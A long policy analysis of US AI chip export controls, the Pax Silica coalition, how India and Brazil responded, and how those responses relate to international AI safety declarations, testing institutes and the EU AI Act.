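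Nobody verifies what members do, because they have promised little that anyone could check. The closest thing is a plan for inspecting cargo. In June Helberg announced Pax Pass, a system starting in Panama that would speed up shipments of valuable AI goods after checking them. In August the State Department invited bids for a similar platform, offering up to $50 million. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the platform would compare cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records to find suspicious shipments, but could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had won the contract. If the platform works, it might catch some smuggled servers, but members would learn nothing from it about one another's policies.

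The texts also contain almost nothing about controlling dangerous AI models, and no request for any government to test models, report accidents or inspect large training runs. In the June text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the signatories support rules that let companies "test, deploy, and scale" AI, which refers to companies' own testing. Helberg told the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". In their February statement, the US and India similarly agreed to align their regulatory systems around growth and entrepreneurship, according to IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics*. Pax Silica may therefore make safety rules harder to agree on, because a government that later wanted mandatory testing would have to explain why that was compatible with what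 it had signed.

### Chips, money and licences

*India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026), an essay for the think tank Carnegie India, calls the promise of access a reversal of the Diffusion Rule. India moved from a tier whose larger purchases needed licences to a group whose members talk of sharing the whole range of AI technology, and Bhandari notes that this came with no licensing requirements "yet". He also wants Washington to assure countries that adopt American technology that they will not lose access to it arbitrarily. None of the published texts contains such an assurance.

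India could already buy the chips, because the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule had in practice restored the benefits of its place in country group A:5. Signing seems to have very little effect on licensing. Singapore and Qatar signed both declarations and still face licence requirements, and BIS gave mostly other reasons for easing the Emirates' terms.

Entrepreneur India reported in February that the United States was testing a "concierge service" to help Pax Silica members buy American AI chips more efficiently. This would be more useful to a company facing a licence backlog than to an Indian company that doesn't need a licence. The interim trade deal that India and the United States reached that month probably mattered more commercially. In it, the two countries said they would significantly increase trade in technology products, including chips for data centres, but they set no quantity.

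Companies announced most of the investment before India joined Pax Silica. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all announced their largest Indian commitments between October and December 2025. The chief executive of Micron, an American memory-chip maker, praised the agreement at the signing ceremony, but his company had announced its Gujarat plant in 2023. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times found no record of how much of that Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full sum would be less than 2 per cent of Google's planned investment in Visakhapatnam.

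The San Francisco text did not change this. Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026), a short explainer for Indian businesses, points out that the text gives India no investment, no manufacturing contract and no automatic access to controlled technology. So far, India has mainly gained a place in the discussion. That could be useful if the working groups start deciding which suppliers count as trusted, because a country outside the groups would have to accept their decision or protest afterwards.

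### Did the tariffs bring India in?

The timing suggests that American pressure was important. India signed on to Pax Silica within weeks of the trade deal that removed Trump's extra tariff over Russian oil. Indian negotiators probably saw signing as an easy way to please Washington.

But pressure from Washington explains less than the dates suggest. Indian politicians and commentators had complained about being left out, so Washington did not have to push India to join. India also signed the San Francisco text nine months after the extra tariff had ended. If pressure did matter, it came from tariffs, because the chip rule that had threatened India had been dropped nine months before India joined in February. India's accession is therefore poor evidence that chip controls draw countries into agreements. The invitation to join supply chains shared by companies and governments seems to have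 influenced India more than its place in the second tier did.

### Magnets from China

India had a strong reason of its own to want suppliers outside China. In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export several rare earths and the magnets made with them, which are used in electric motors. Indian carmakers ran short, and Maruti Suzuki, the largest, cut its near-term production plan for its first electric car by about two thirds. That summer Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, sent several hundred Chinese engineers home from its Indian factories, and Indian officials suspected that Beijing was involved.

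In November 2025, before the first Pax Silica summit, India's cabinet responded by approving 7,280 crore rupees (about $800 million) to start making rare earth magnets domestically. The coalition, which included Australia, a miner of rare earths, and Japan, a maker of magnets, was therefore offering something India was already paying for. India had also acted against Chinese technology long before Pax Silica, banning TikTok in 2020 and keeping Huawei out of its 5G networks. Bhandari expects that any ban on Chinese companies in India's AI supply chain would follow the same pattern and come "not at the behest of Washington".

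Still, fear of China does not explain everything India did. India's relations with Beijing were improving in 2025, and the two countries resumed direct flights that October. India imported about $113 billion of goods from China in the year to March 2025, much of it electronics and components, and a declaration about "excessive dependencies" does not replace any of those imports. The cut-offs explain why India found the subject attractive, but not why it was satisfied with a text that gave it no magnets.

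### Strategic autonomy and the American cut-off

Indians who put strategic autonomy first, meaning the freedom to choose partners issue by issue, worry about dependence on the United States as well. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, from email and other services after the European Union sanctioned the company. No Indian law required the cut-off. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. The older refusals over the Cray computer and the cryogenic engine also support this concern.

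Some critics see Pax Silica as exchanging one dependence for another. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, from the Washington affiliate of an Indian think tank, acknowledges complaints that the group is centred on the United States and that its texts are not binding. It presents this structure as a strength, because Washington can sign a general declaration with everyone and then make separate agreements that use what each partner does best. In those separate negotiations, however, India faces a much stronger partner alone. Critics cannot easily complain both that the texts are not binding and that Pax Silica makes India dependent, since a text that does not bind India takes away little of its autonomy.

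Their argument is stronger when applied to what India builds on top of the declaration. A data centre full of Nvidia chips ties its owner to American software, spare parts and export policy for years, whatever the government has signed. India's freedom from licences also remains at the discretion of the Secretary of Commerce. Bhandari welcomes Pax Silica but thinks India will go on hedging against any "crippling dependence" on the United States.

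### Indian models on American chips

The hedge is most visible in AI models. In April 2025 the IndiaAI Mission chose Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bangalore, to build a model trained from scratch in India, and allotted it 4,096 H100 chips for six months. Sarvam released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. At 40 per cent efficiency, the allotted chips could perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in six months, roughly a quarter of the amount at which the Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a model. That is enough for India to gain engineers who can train large models, and to build systems that handle Indian languages well, but not enough to match the leading American or Chinese laboratories.

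India has also been pragmatic about Chinese models. When DeepSeek's app became popular in January 2025, India accounted for about 16 per cent of its early downloads, more than any other country, according to the analytics company Appfigures. The finance ministry told its staff not to use DeepSeek or ChatGPT on office computers because it worried about confidential documents. In the same week, Vaishnaw said that India would host DeepSeek's models on its own servers, which would keep users' data in the country. The Indian company Krutrim soon offered the models on its cloud.

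Models with public weights appeal to a country worried about cut-offs, because neither Beijing nor Washington can take back a copy that an Indian company has already downloaded. The June statement endorses "both open and closed-source models" as long as they are "trusted", but it does not define "trusted". Nobody knows how much Indian companies rely on Chinese weights, because a free download leaves no trade record. Adoption may reflect price more than foreign policy.

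Bhandari notes that India's computing power comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Google's own AI processors. He thinks Indian companies might well buy cheap Chinese hardware if they could, even over domestic equipment, but American controls on chipmaking have left Chinese suppliers struggling to meet demand at home. India's own chip industry is years from making comparable chips. The large factory that Tata is building in Gujarat is designed for chips of 28 nanometres and above, several generations behind those in an H100. Indian companies do make power supplies and switchgear for large data centres, which could give them a real place in a supply chain but would not end India's dependence on Nvidia.

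India can hedge against losing an American model much better than against losing American chips. The PARAM supercomputers of the 1990s similarly gave India skills and a fallback but still ran on imported processors. This pattern also fits the texts India signed, which leave it free to keep building. Hedging probably best explains the terms India accepted, while the trouble with Chinese supplies better explains why it wanted to join a supply-chain group.

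### Which club to refuse

Washington may make this balancing harder. In July 2026 China launched its own World AI Cooperation Organisation with 29 signatories, and a month later it had 38, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). In August Reuters saw a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed the June statement. The draft warned that any country joining the Chinese organisation would lose its place in the American coalition. Kazakhstan was then the only country known to be in both.

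India had therefore stayed out of the Chinese organisation, which was little sacrifice because it did not want Beijing to lead on AI. But in September it hosted the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes China, Russia and Brazil, and they issued a joint declaration, published in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026). The United States still welcomed India in San Francisco two months later. So far, the United States has objected only to countries joining both AI groups, and not to India's other friendships.

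A request for Indian customs officers to stop a shipment of AI servers to China would be harder to meet. India controls exports of powerful computers under the Wassenaar list, but it has not announced a policy of refusing the same buyers as Washington.

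## Brazil: named as a diversion risk

Until November 2026, a Brazilian company with no Chinese parent could buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence, as an Indian company still can. The November rule ended that for Brazil, which is one of five countries that BIS lists as diversion risks and the only one in Latin America (Lucas, 2026, *Brasil é único país da América Latina incluído em lista dos EUA*). Brazil had been quarrelling with Washington for more than a year over tariffs, the trial of a former president and the treatment of American technology companies, so many Brazilians doubted that the listing was only about chips.

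*EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (Queiroz, 2026) describes the rule as a way for Washington to approve or refuse each sale to Brazil by its own criteria. The rule does not ban sales, although some early headlines implied that it did. Private and public buyers, including federal universities, need a licence unless they are US-owned. Queiroz also expects trouble for Brazil's plans for a "sovereign" cloud, because American limits on who may use a server still apply when the server is in Brazil.

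### The building site at Pecém

BIS lists Brazil for the same reason as the other four countries, a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Queiroz calls the listing preventive and notes that BIS names no Brazilian company. In a statement quoted in Folha de S.Paulo's *EUA incluem Brasil em lista de países com restrições para comprar chips* (2026), the Commerce Department mentions the general aim of closing the gap on remote access.

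The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) says the most likely reason is a data centre in Pecém, a port in the north-eastern state of Ceará. Omnia, a Brazilian company, began building the 300-megawatt site in early 2026 for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. It would be ByteDance's largest data centre outside China and is part of a $10 billion project, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Data center da ByteDance no Brasil enfrenta restrição dos EUA* (2026). The area has plenty of wind and solar power, and nearby Fortaleza has South America's largest hub of undersea cables. On 6 November, ten days before BIS published the rule, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was considering a second, larger phase. ByteDance had also held early talks about a separate site outside the port to serve Brazilian customers, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly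 weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026).

ByteDance says the first site will serve only TikTok, in markets other than the United States, Europe, China and Brazil, and is not designed for training AI. That might bring it under the rule's exemption for recommender systems. The exemption matters because, at two kilowatts a chip, 301 of Nvidia's B200s would exceed the threshold for Chinese customers while using only 0.2 per cent of the site's power. But Machado da Costa (2026) warns in *Exceção dos EUA não garante chips para data center do TikTok* that the exemption does not guarantee the chips. Whoever buys the servers still seems to need a licence, a Brazilian buyer because of the November listing and ByteDance because of the 2023 ownership test.

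Pecém is a weaker explanation for the listing than it appears. The new control on remote access applies to data centres anywhere in the world, so BIS could have restricted ByteDance's use of the site without listing Brazil. The listing adds a licence requirement for Brazilian buyers who have no Chinese customers. BIS may have wanted to see every large shipment to Brazil because Chinese companies were expanding there. Alibaba had also announced two Brazilian data centres in August. Politics may also have played a part. Bjorn Beam of the consultancy Arcano Research suggested that President Trump might want to show strength because he had not wanted President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva to win re-election in October.

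The clearest effect so far is on credit. Five banks, including Citigroup, Santander and Bank of China, began arranging a $1.2 billion loan to Omnia around September and planned to finish in November. They missed that date, and some that had already approved the loan suspended their commitments and will have to reassess the risks. Construction has continued. Michelle Nie Duncan, a researcher at CNAS, told Bloomberg that the rule makes Chinese investment in Brazilian data centres more complex but not impossible, because Nvidia and other exporters can still apply for licences. The banks may well return once an exporter gets a licence.

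### The government's own supercomputer

The rule also affects the Brazilian government as a buyer. On 20 August 2026 the government invited bids for a supercomputer to train AI models, costing up to 959 million reais (about $170 million). It wants to install the machine at Macaíba, near Natal, and expects it to be among the ten most powerful in the world. The tender at first named software that only Nvidia makes, and a correction in September added AMD's equivalent. Either way the chips would be American designs, and the purchase now needs a US licence, according to officials quoted in Folha de S.Paulo's *Compra de supercomputador de IA por Lula dependerá de aval* (2026).

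Those officials, from the science and foreign ministries, said anonymously that it made no sense to treat a government as a suspect in smuggling to China. The day after BIS published the rule, the government was assessing its impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). This assessment and the officials' irritated remarks are early reactions that give little idea of what Brazil will eventually do.

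The licence gives Washington room to bargain. The Commerce Department issues it, but the State, Defense and Energy departments can object, and the president can settle a dispute between them. Officials will consider how well Brazil controls its own exports, which the Trump administration has criticised in documents, and how far it cooperates with American enforcement. Brazil belongs to two of the four main export control groups, one fewer than India, and has not joined Pax Silica. Beam thought Washington would approve a research machine with clear limits on access but would probably ask for concessions. Alcides Peron, who teaches international relations at the University of Campinas, expects Washington to ask about a contract in which Huawei agreed to transfer technology to Brazil.

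The supercomputer was already late before the American rule, so the rule will not be the reason if Brazil ends the year without a supplier. Two weeks before the rule, *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027* (Queiroz, 2026) reported that on 29 October the foundation handling the purchase cancelled the session for opening bids and ordered another revision of the technical specifications. Bidders will get a fresh 35 working days once the foundation republishes the tender, which pushes the choice of supplier into 2027.

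Brazil's software industry wants to negotiate. The trade association ABES warned on 17 November that the rule could raise costs, discourage investment and favour American companies over Brazilian ones. According to Lucas, ABES asked the government and businesses to approach the American authorities together. It did not ask for retaliation, perhaps because its members need the chips.

### Tariffs and a sanctioned judge

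The wider dispute began on 9 July 2025, when Trump threatened a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods. Former president Jair Bolsonaro was on trial, accused of plotting a coup after losing the 2022 election, and Trump called the trial a "witch hunt" in a letter to Lula. He also objected to orders from Brazil's Supreme Court to American social media companies. The United States had a trade surplus with Brazil, which made it hard to see the tariff as a trade measure. The tariff took effect on 6 August, with exemptions for nearly 700 categories of goods, including aircraft, orange juice and oil.

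On 30 July the US Treasury also sanctioned Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court justice in charge of Bolsonaro's case. It used the Global Magnitsky Act, a law aimed at human rights abusers and corrupt officials, and accused him of arbitrary detentions and censorship.

Part of the Brazilian opposition had asked for this. Bolsonaro's son Eduardo, a congressman, had moved to the United States and lobbied for sanctions on the judge. Others on the right were in a more awkward position because the tariff would hurt exporters in their states. The governor of São Paulo, a Bolsonaro ally, first blamed Lula for the tariff, then sought talks with American diplomats on behalf of local companies.

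The trial continued despite the pressure, and in September 2025 the court convicted Bolsonaro and sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison. Lula's government offered exporters credit and began the procedure for retaliating under a new reciprocity law, but did not impose counter-tariffs. In one series of polls, Lula's approval rose from 43 per cent in July to 46 per cent in August, so standing up to Washington at least did not reduce his support at home.

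Brazil could refuse without serious economic damage. In 2024 the United States bought about 12 per cent of its exports and China about 28 per cent. Brazilian sales to the United States fell by nearly 7 per cent in 2025, but total exports reached a record. In November 2025 Trump exempted coffee, beef and other foods from the extra tariff, as American shoppers complained about prices. The following February the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law he had used did not authorise tariffs.

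### Brazilian banks between two laws

The sanctions on Moraes caused more trouble for Brazilian banks than for him. American banks and companies could not deal with him, and a foreign bank that gave him significant help risked being sanctioned itself. Brazil's big banks have branches in the United States, borrow dollars there and issue cards on American networks, so none of them could easily ignore the US Treasury.

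On 18 August 2025 another Supreme Court justice, Flávio Dino, ruled that foreign laws and orders have no automatic effect in Brazil. The case was about Brazilian towns suing mining companies abroad, but he had the ruling sent to the central bank and the banking federation, so he clearly also had American orders to banks in mind. Moraes then said that Brazilian courts could punish banks that blocked assets in Brazil on American orders. The largest banks lost about 42 billion reais in market value in a day.

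European companies had been in a similar position under the EU's blocking statute, but they could leave Iran and give a commercial reason. A Brazilian bank could hardly claim a commercial reason for closing a Supreme Court judge's account. The banks sought a compromise. One reportedly blocked Moraes's American-brand credit card and offered him one from Elo, a Brazilian network. This protected the bank's dollar business without affecting his account in reais.

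Nobody resolved the conflict between the two laws. The United States lifted the sanctions on 12 December 2025, after Trump and Lula began talking again. An American official cited a bill, passed two days earlier by Brazil's lower house, that would shorten the sentences of people convicted over the coup plot. Supporters of the sanctions could credit them for the bill, although Bolsonaro's allies in Congress had been seeking an amnesty since before the sanctions.

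Companies subject to the chip rule have an easier choice, because no Brazilian law obliges a data centre to serve a Chinese customer. But if Omnia failed to deliver the capacity that ByteDance has agreed to buy and blamed the lack of a US licence, a Brazilian court hearing the dispute would have to decide whether US export law excuses a company in Ceará from its contract.

### A complaint in Geneva

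Washington raised duties on Brazilian goods again in 2026, and talks that began in September had not given Brazil what it wanted, according to Galão (2026), in *Governo Trump impõe restrições tecnológicas e comerciais ao Brasil*. Brazil asked the World Trade Organization to investigate that year's increases. The United States blocked the request on 24 November, and Brazil plans to submit it again in December. A single country cannot block a second request, so the investigation should go ahead.

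Because the organisation's appellate body still has no members, Brazil may win the case and gain little more than a justification for retaliating. The complaint covers only tariffs, not the chip rule, which the United States would defend on security grounds.

Other events that month made the chip rule look like part of a campaign. Trump announced that he had told the Philippines to stop buying Brazilian food and to take all its farm imports from the United States from January 2027. He also threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad. Such a tax could cancel out the exemption for US-owned buyers, and Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo could lose some of the projects they expect. Different people in Washington may be behind the tariffs and the chip rule, as seems to have been true of the chip rule and the San Francisco Declaration in Singapore's case. But Brazilian officials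 have to respond to all of these measures together, and if the government sees the chip rule as punishment for its politics, it has less reason to believe that better export controls would get Brazil off the list.

### Rules for AI and for platforms

Brazil was writing its own AI law before Trump returned to office. The Senate passed bill 2338/2023 in December 2024. Unlike the American chip rules, the bill deals with AI safety. The Senate's version bans a few uses of AI and requires developers and users of high-risk systems to assess the systems' effects and report serious incidents to the authorities. Fines can reach 50 million reais or 2 per cent of turnover.

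To win over the opposition, Brazilian senators had already weakened the bill by taking social media companies' recommendation algorithms off the list of high-risk systems. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, where a special committee started work in May 2025 but had not voted by the end of the year. American pressure may have given opponents another argument for delay, but the deputies also disagreed about payments to copyright holders, the burden on small companies and the powers of the regulator, all of which were in dispute before the tariff.

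Brazil's record on regulating large technology platforms is easier to interpret, because the tariff letter included direct complaints about it. On 17 September 2025, six weeks after the tariff took effect, Lula signed a law protecting children online and sent Congress a bill giving the competition authority new powers over large digital companies. In November 2026 the lower house was preparing to vote on what The Brazilian Report called the "Big Tech bill". If the tariff was meant to deter Brazil from regulating American platforms, it had not done so after fifteen months.

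Brazil was also trying to attract data centres at the time. On the day he signed the child protection law, Lula issued a temporary tax break for them, and in September 2026 he signed a permanent law that suspends taxes on their imported equipment. After his re-election he promised to speed up investment in the industry. The chip rule works against this policy more than against any other, because a tax break on servers is worth little to a Brazilian company that cannot get them. Brazil planned to serve both American and Chinese customers. Souza, a columnist, argues in *Data center no Brasil* that the rule is aimed at the computing that Brazil wants to sell abroad.

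### One American machine and one Chinese

Brazil's purchases from China are the best place to look for estrangement from the United States, but they began before the rule. *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) reports that by 12 August 2026 the government had changed its plan from one supercomputer to two, one American and one Chinese, and expected to spend about 2 billion reais on them. *Brasil crea iniciativa de supercomputadoras con IA* (2026), a Reuters story in La República, also describes the government splitting its projects between the two countries. When Lula announced the American-designed machine, he said, "Neither the Chinese nor the Americans are better than us."

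Folha de S.Paulo also reported in November that the use of Chinese AI was growing in Brazil through government contracts and cloud prices 40 per cent lower. Price may explain this as much as diplomacy does. Another reason, according to Peron, is that few suppliers would accept terms like those Brazil got from Huawei.

The one notable step since the rule has come from Serpro, the state company that runs much of the federal government's computing. *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial* (Machado da Costa, 2026) reported on 3 December that Serpro has finished testing Huawei equipment and is negotiating its installation. Despite the timing, the talks more likely continue the August plan than respond to Washington. Serpro had completed its tests about two weeks after the rule took effect, and a state company would usually need longer than that to obtain and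 test equipment. Still, the licence requirement gives both sides a reason to hurry, and Huawei has a selling point it lacked in October, if it can make enough chips to export.

The 2025 tariff and sanctions may have encouraged the August plan, since officials who had watched Washington penalise a judge could reasonably want a second supplier. But Brazil's national AI plan of July 2024 had already called for domestic computing power and, by Peron's account, a wider range of suppliers. Brazil's preference for international forums outside American control also predates the dispute. The BRICS leaders endorsed a central role for the UN in governing AI at their Rio de Janeiro summit three days before Trump sent his letter, and Brazil had spent thirty years outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it disliked rules that the great powers wrote for others. American coercion seems mainly to have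 strengthened preferences that Brazil already had.

The supercomputer licence will be a better test than anything said in November. Brazil wants one research machine and some commercial data centres, and nobody has offered it the kind of access to chips that persuaded G42 to drop Huawei. If the United States makes dropping Huawei a condition of the licence, Brazil would give up the second supplier it has just paid for and still need another licence for the next generation of chips.

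## AI safety agreements and who joins them

If Washington attaches conditions to Brazil's supercomputer licence, they will probably concern Huawei, customer checks and export controls. A condition about AI safety could draw on few international rules. As of December 2026, no treaty obliges governments to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities or to report accidents with them. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention is a treaty, but it mainly aims to protect human rights and democracy. Governments have also produced summit declarations, a network of testing institutes and a UN scientific panel. Some jurisdictions, notably the European Union and California, have enforceable safety rules for the companies making leading models, but these are their own laws rather than agreements with countries like India or Brazil.

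### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 governments and the EU agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, and they resolved to study the risks together and meet again. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates all nominated experts to its advisory panel.

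Ministers came closer to a rule at the AI Seoul Summit the following May. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they planned to define thresholds beyond which a model would pose severe risks without precautions. Their examples included a model that could help terrorists make biological weapons and one that could evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals for the next summit, in Paris. India, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates signed, but Brazil and China did not.

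The plan had disappeared by February 2025, when France and India chaired the Paris summit. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains no thresholds. Its signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety and promised to keep working on transparency and risks to "information integrity". India, Brazil and the Emirates signed, but Saudi Arabia is not on the list. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that Britain refused partly because it thought the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance". The United States also refused, and Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation.

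In New Delhi a year later, governments talked mostly about access and growth. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as big on investment and thinner on binding commitments. The final list from the AI Impact Summit (2026) has 92 endorsers, including the United States, China and all four middle powers. Agreement was easy because the declaration requires so little that a government could hardly break it. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "risk". The endorsers did recognise the importance of security in AI systems and take note of a shared library of testing tools.

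### Testing institutes, the UN and BRICS

Government institutes that test AI models do more practical work. Ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on AI safety science in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government, and a network of institutes formed that year. Its members dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. India has had a safety institute since 2025 but does not belong to the network.

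In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. It covers how to make results comparable and how to draw out everything a model can do, since a careless test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Governments would need this groundwork if they ever made testing compulsory. But the guidance does not require developers to open their models to testing. Members also have national aims, and the American institute will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, according to NIST (2026), its parent agency.

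The UN process includes every country. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to civilian AI. The panel may assess risks but may not prescribe policy. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's 40 experts in February 2026. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Bengio, one of its two chairs, warned that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

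The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva a few days later. Participants called for an "inclusive" governance system and a narrower digital divide, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) also treats the gap between the two AI superpowers and everyone else as the meeting's central issue. Many governments seem to fear being left without AI at least as much as they fear AI itself. For the United States, the White House official Michael Kratsios had rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the UN in September 2025. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, no other country pushed back, and China sided with the developing countries.

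BRICS leaders took a position similar to China's in their July 2025 statement on AI in Rio de Janeiro. They wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance and stressed open-source development, developing countries' access to technology and each state's right to regulate AI through its own laws. They acknowledged risks but proposed no tests or limits for powerful models.

| Text or body | India | Brazil | UAE | Saudi Arabia | What it obliges members to do |
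|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing binding; study risks and meet again |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Nothing binding; a plan to define severe risks |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Nothing binding; general priorities |
| BRICS statement on AI, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Nothing binding; support for a central UN role |
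| UN panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | By consensus | By consensus | By consensus | By consensus | Nothing beyond the UN's own work |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing binding; voluntary tools and principles |
| Network of testing institutes, July 2026 | No | No | No | No | Share methods |

Saudi Arabia's position on the BRICS statement is unclear because the group counted it as a member, but the Saudi government had not confirmed joining.

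### Did the chip rules change who signed?

Chip rules do not seem to have driven countries out of AI safety talks. The Gulf states faced the restrictions first, yet Saudi Arabia and the Emirates joined the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after BIS announced their licence requirement on 17 October 2023, and both signed again in Seoul. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates in its middle tier, and four weeks later India co-chaired the Paris summit with France. Saudi Arabia did not sign in Paris, but the Emirates did. Brazil missed Seoul at a time when its companies could buy chips freely.

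The chip controls do not seem to have led governments to join AI safety agreements, since no published chip deal depends on signing one. In May 2024, a month after Microsoft invested in G42, the Abu Dhabi company joined 15 other AI developers in making voluntary safety promises in Seoul. Another Abu Dhabi developer, the Technology Innovation Institute, was among them. The companies promised to set limits on the risks their models could pose, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it within those limits. The chip controls may have encouraged G42 to sign, because it was trying to look trustworthy to Washington at the time, but the published terms of its chip deals do not mention the promise.

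Attending a summit is a weak sign of whether a government is estranged, because it gives up nothing by signing a declaration and can use the summit to air its complaints. Its decision on joining an agreement that required inspections would show more. On the evidence so far, the United States has changed its position more than India, Brazil or the Gulf states. It signed at Bletchley and Seoul, refused in Paris, voted against the UN panel, and endorsed the New Delhi text, which did not contain the word "risk".

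### The EU's rules for foreign models

The EU AI Act of 2024 is also a unilateral measure, but its stated aims include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Its rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, apply to any company that offers one in the EU, wherever it is based. The developer must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright, with some exemptions for open models. A developer outside the EU must usually also appoint a representative inside it.

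Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold for model weights. The developer has to test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Sarvam could pass the Act's threshold in about ten weeks if it trained one model on all 4,096 H100s that India allotted to it. An Indian company that wanted European customers might therefore have to follow these rules fairly soon.

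The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach these duties up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When legislators amended the Act in 2026, they postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring to December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028, but they didn't change the enforcement date for general-purpose models.

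A company that does not offer its models in Europe can ignore the EU AI Act's rules for large models. That may be one reason why India, which gathered governments in Delhi to oppose the EU's airline charge, has organised nothing similar against the Act. Another is that few Indian or Brazilian companies make models this large, so the costs fall mainly on American and Chinese companies. The American chip rules are harder to avoid, because a Malaysian data centre needs permission to serve a Chinese customer even if it has no American customers.

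In guidelines published in November 2025, India's IT ministry relied on existing law and voluntary measures and saw no need yet for a separate AI law. The ministry also proposed a national database of AI incidents, which could one day exchange reports with Europe's. Brazil's bill 2338 is much closer to the EU's AI Act, since it sorts AI systems by risk and requires incident reports. Brazil had already modelled its 2018 data protection law on Europe's. The lower house has moved slowly on the AI bill, but if the bill passes, Brazil will have adopted a similar rule without any threat from Brussels, and could keep it if Europe weakened its own. The chip rules have produced nothing comparable on safety.

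### Chips in exchange for safety rules

The United States and a few allies control the supply of advanced chips. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that they form a group whose members make three commitments. Each member would regulate the development of the most powerful models on its own territory. Together, the members would share the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. Other governments would then have a reason to accept the same rules. The paper's title recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology.

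Buyers matter to this scheme because some can now own enough chips to train a leading model. The 35,000 GB300s that Washington authorised for G42 in 2025 could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about five weeks at 40 per cent efficiency.

Washington would have to go first, because it cannot credibly ask Brazil to require testing if no federal law requires it of American companies. It has also argued against restrictive rules, both at the UN and in Pax Silica. A later administration might think differently and would still have chips to offer, but buyers would have to believe that the offer would last. The Diffusion Rule lasted four months, so a sensible government would want something closer to the Emirates' thirty-year nuclear agreement.

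India's nuclear history raises another problem for O'Keefe. The suppliers offered India technology in exchange for inspections, and India refused for decades, until they waived the condition. Because Washington wants India as a counterweight to China, India might expect similar treatment over AI. Supporters can point to Brazil, which accepted inspections, though for reasons of its own that may not apply to AI.

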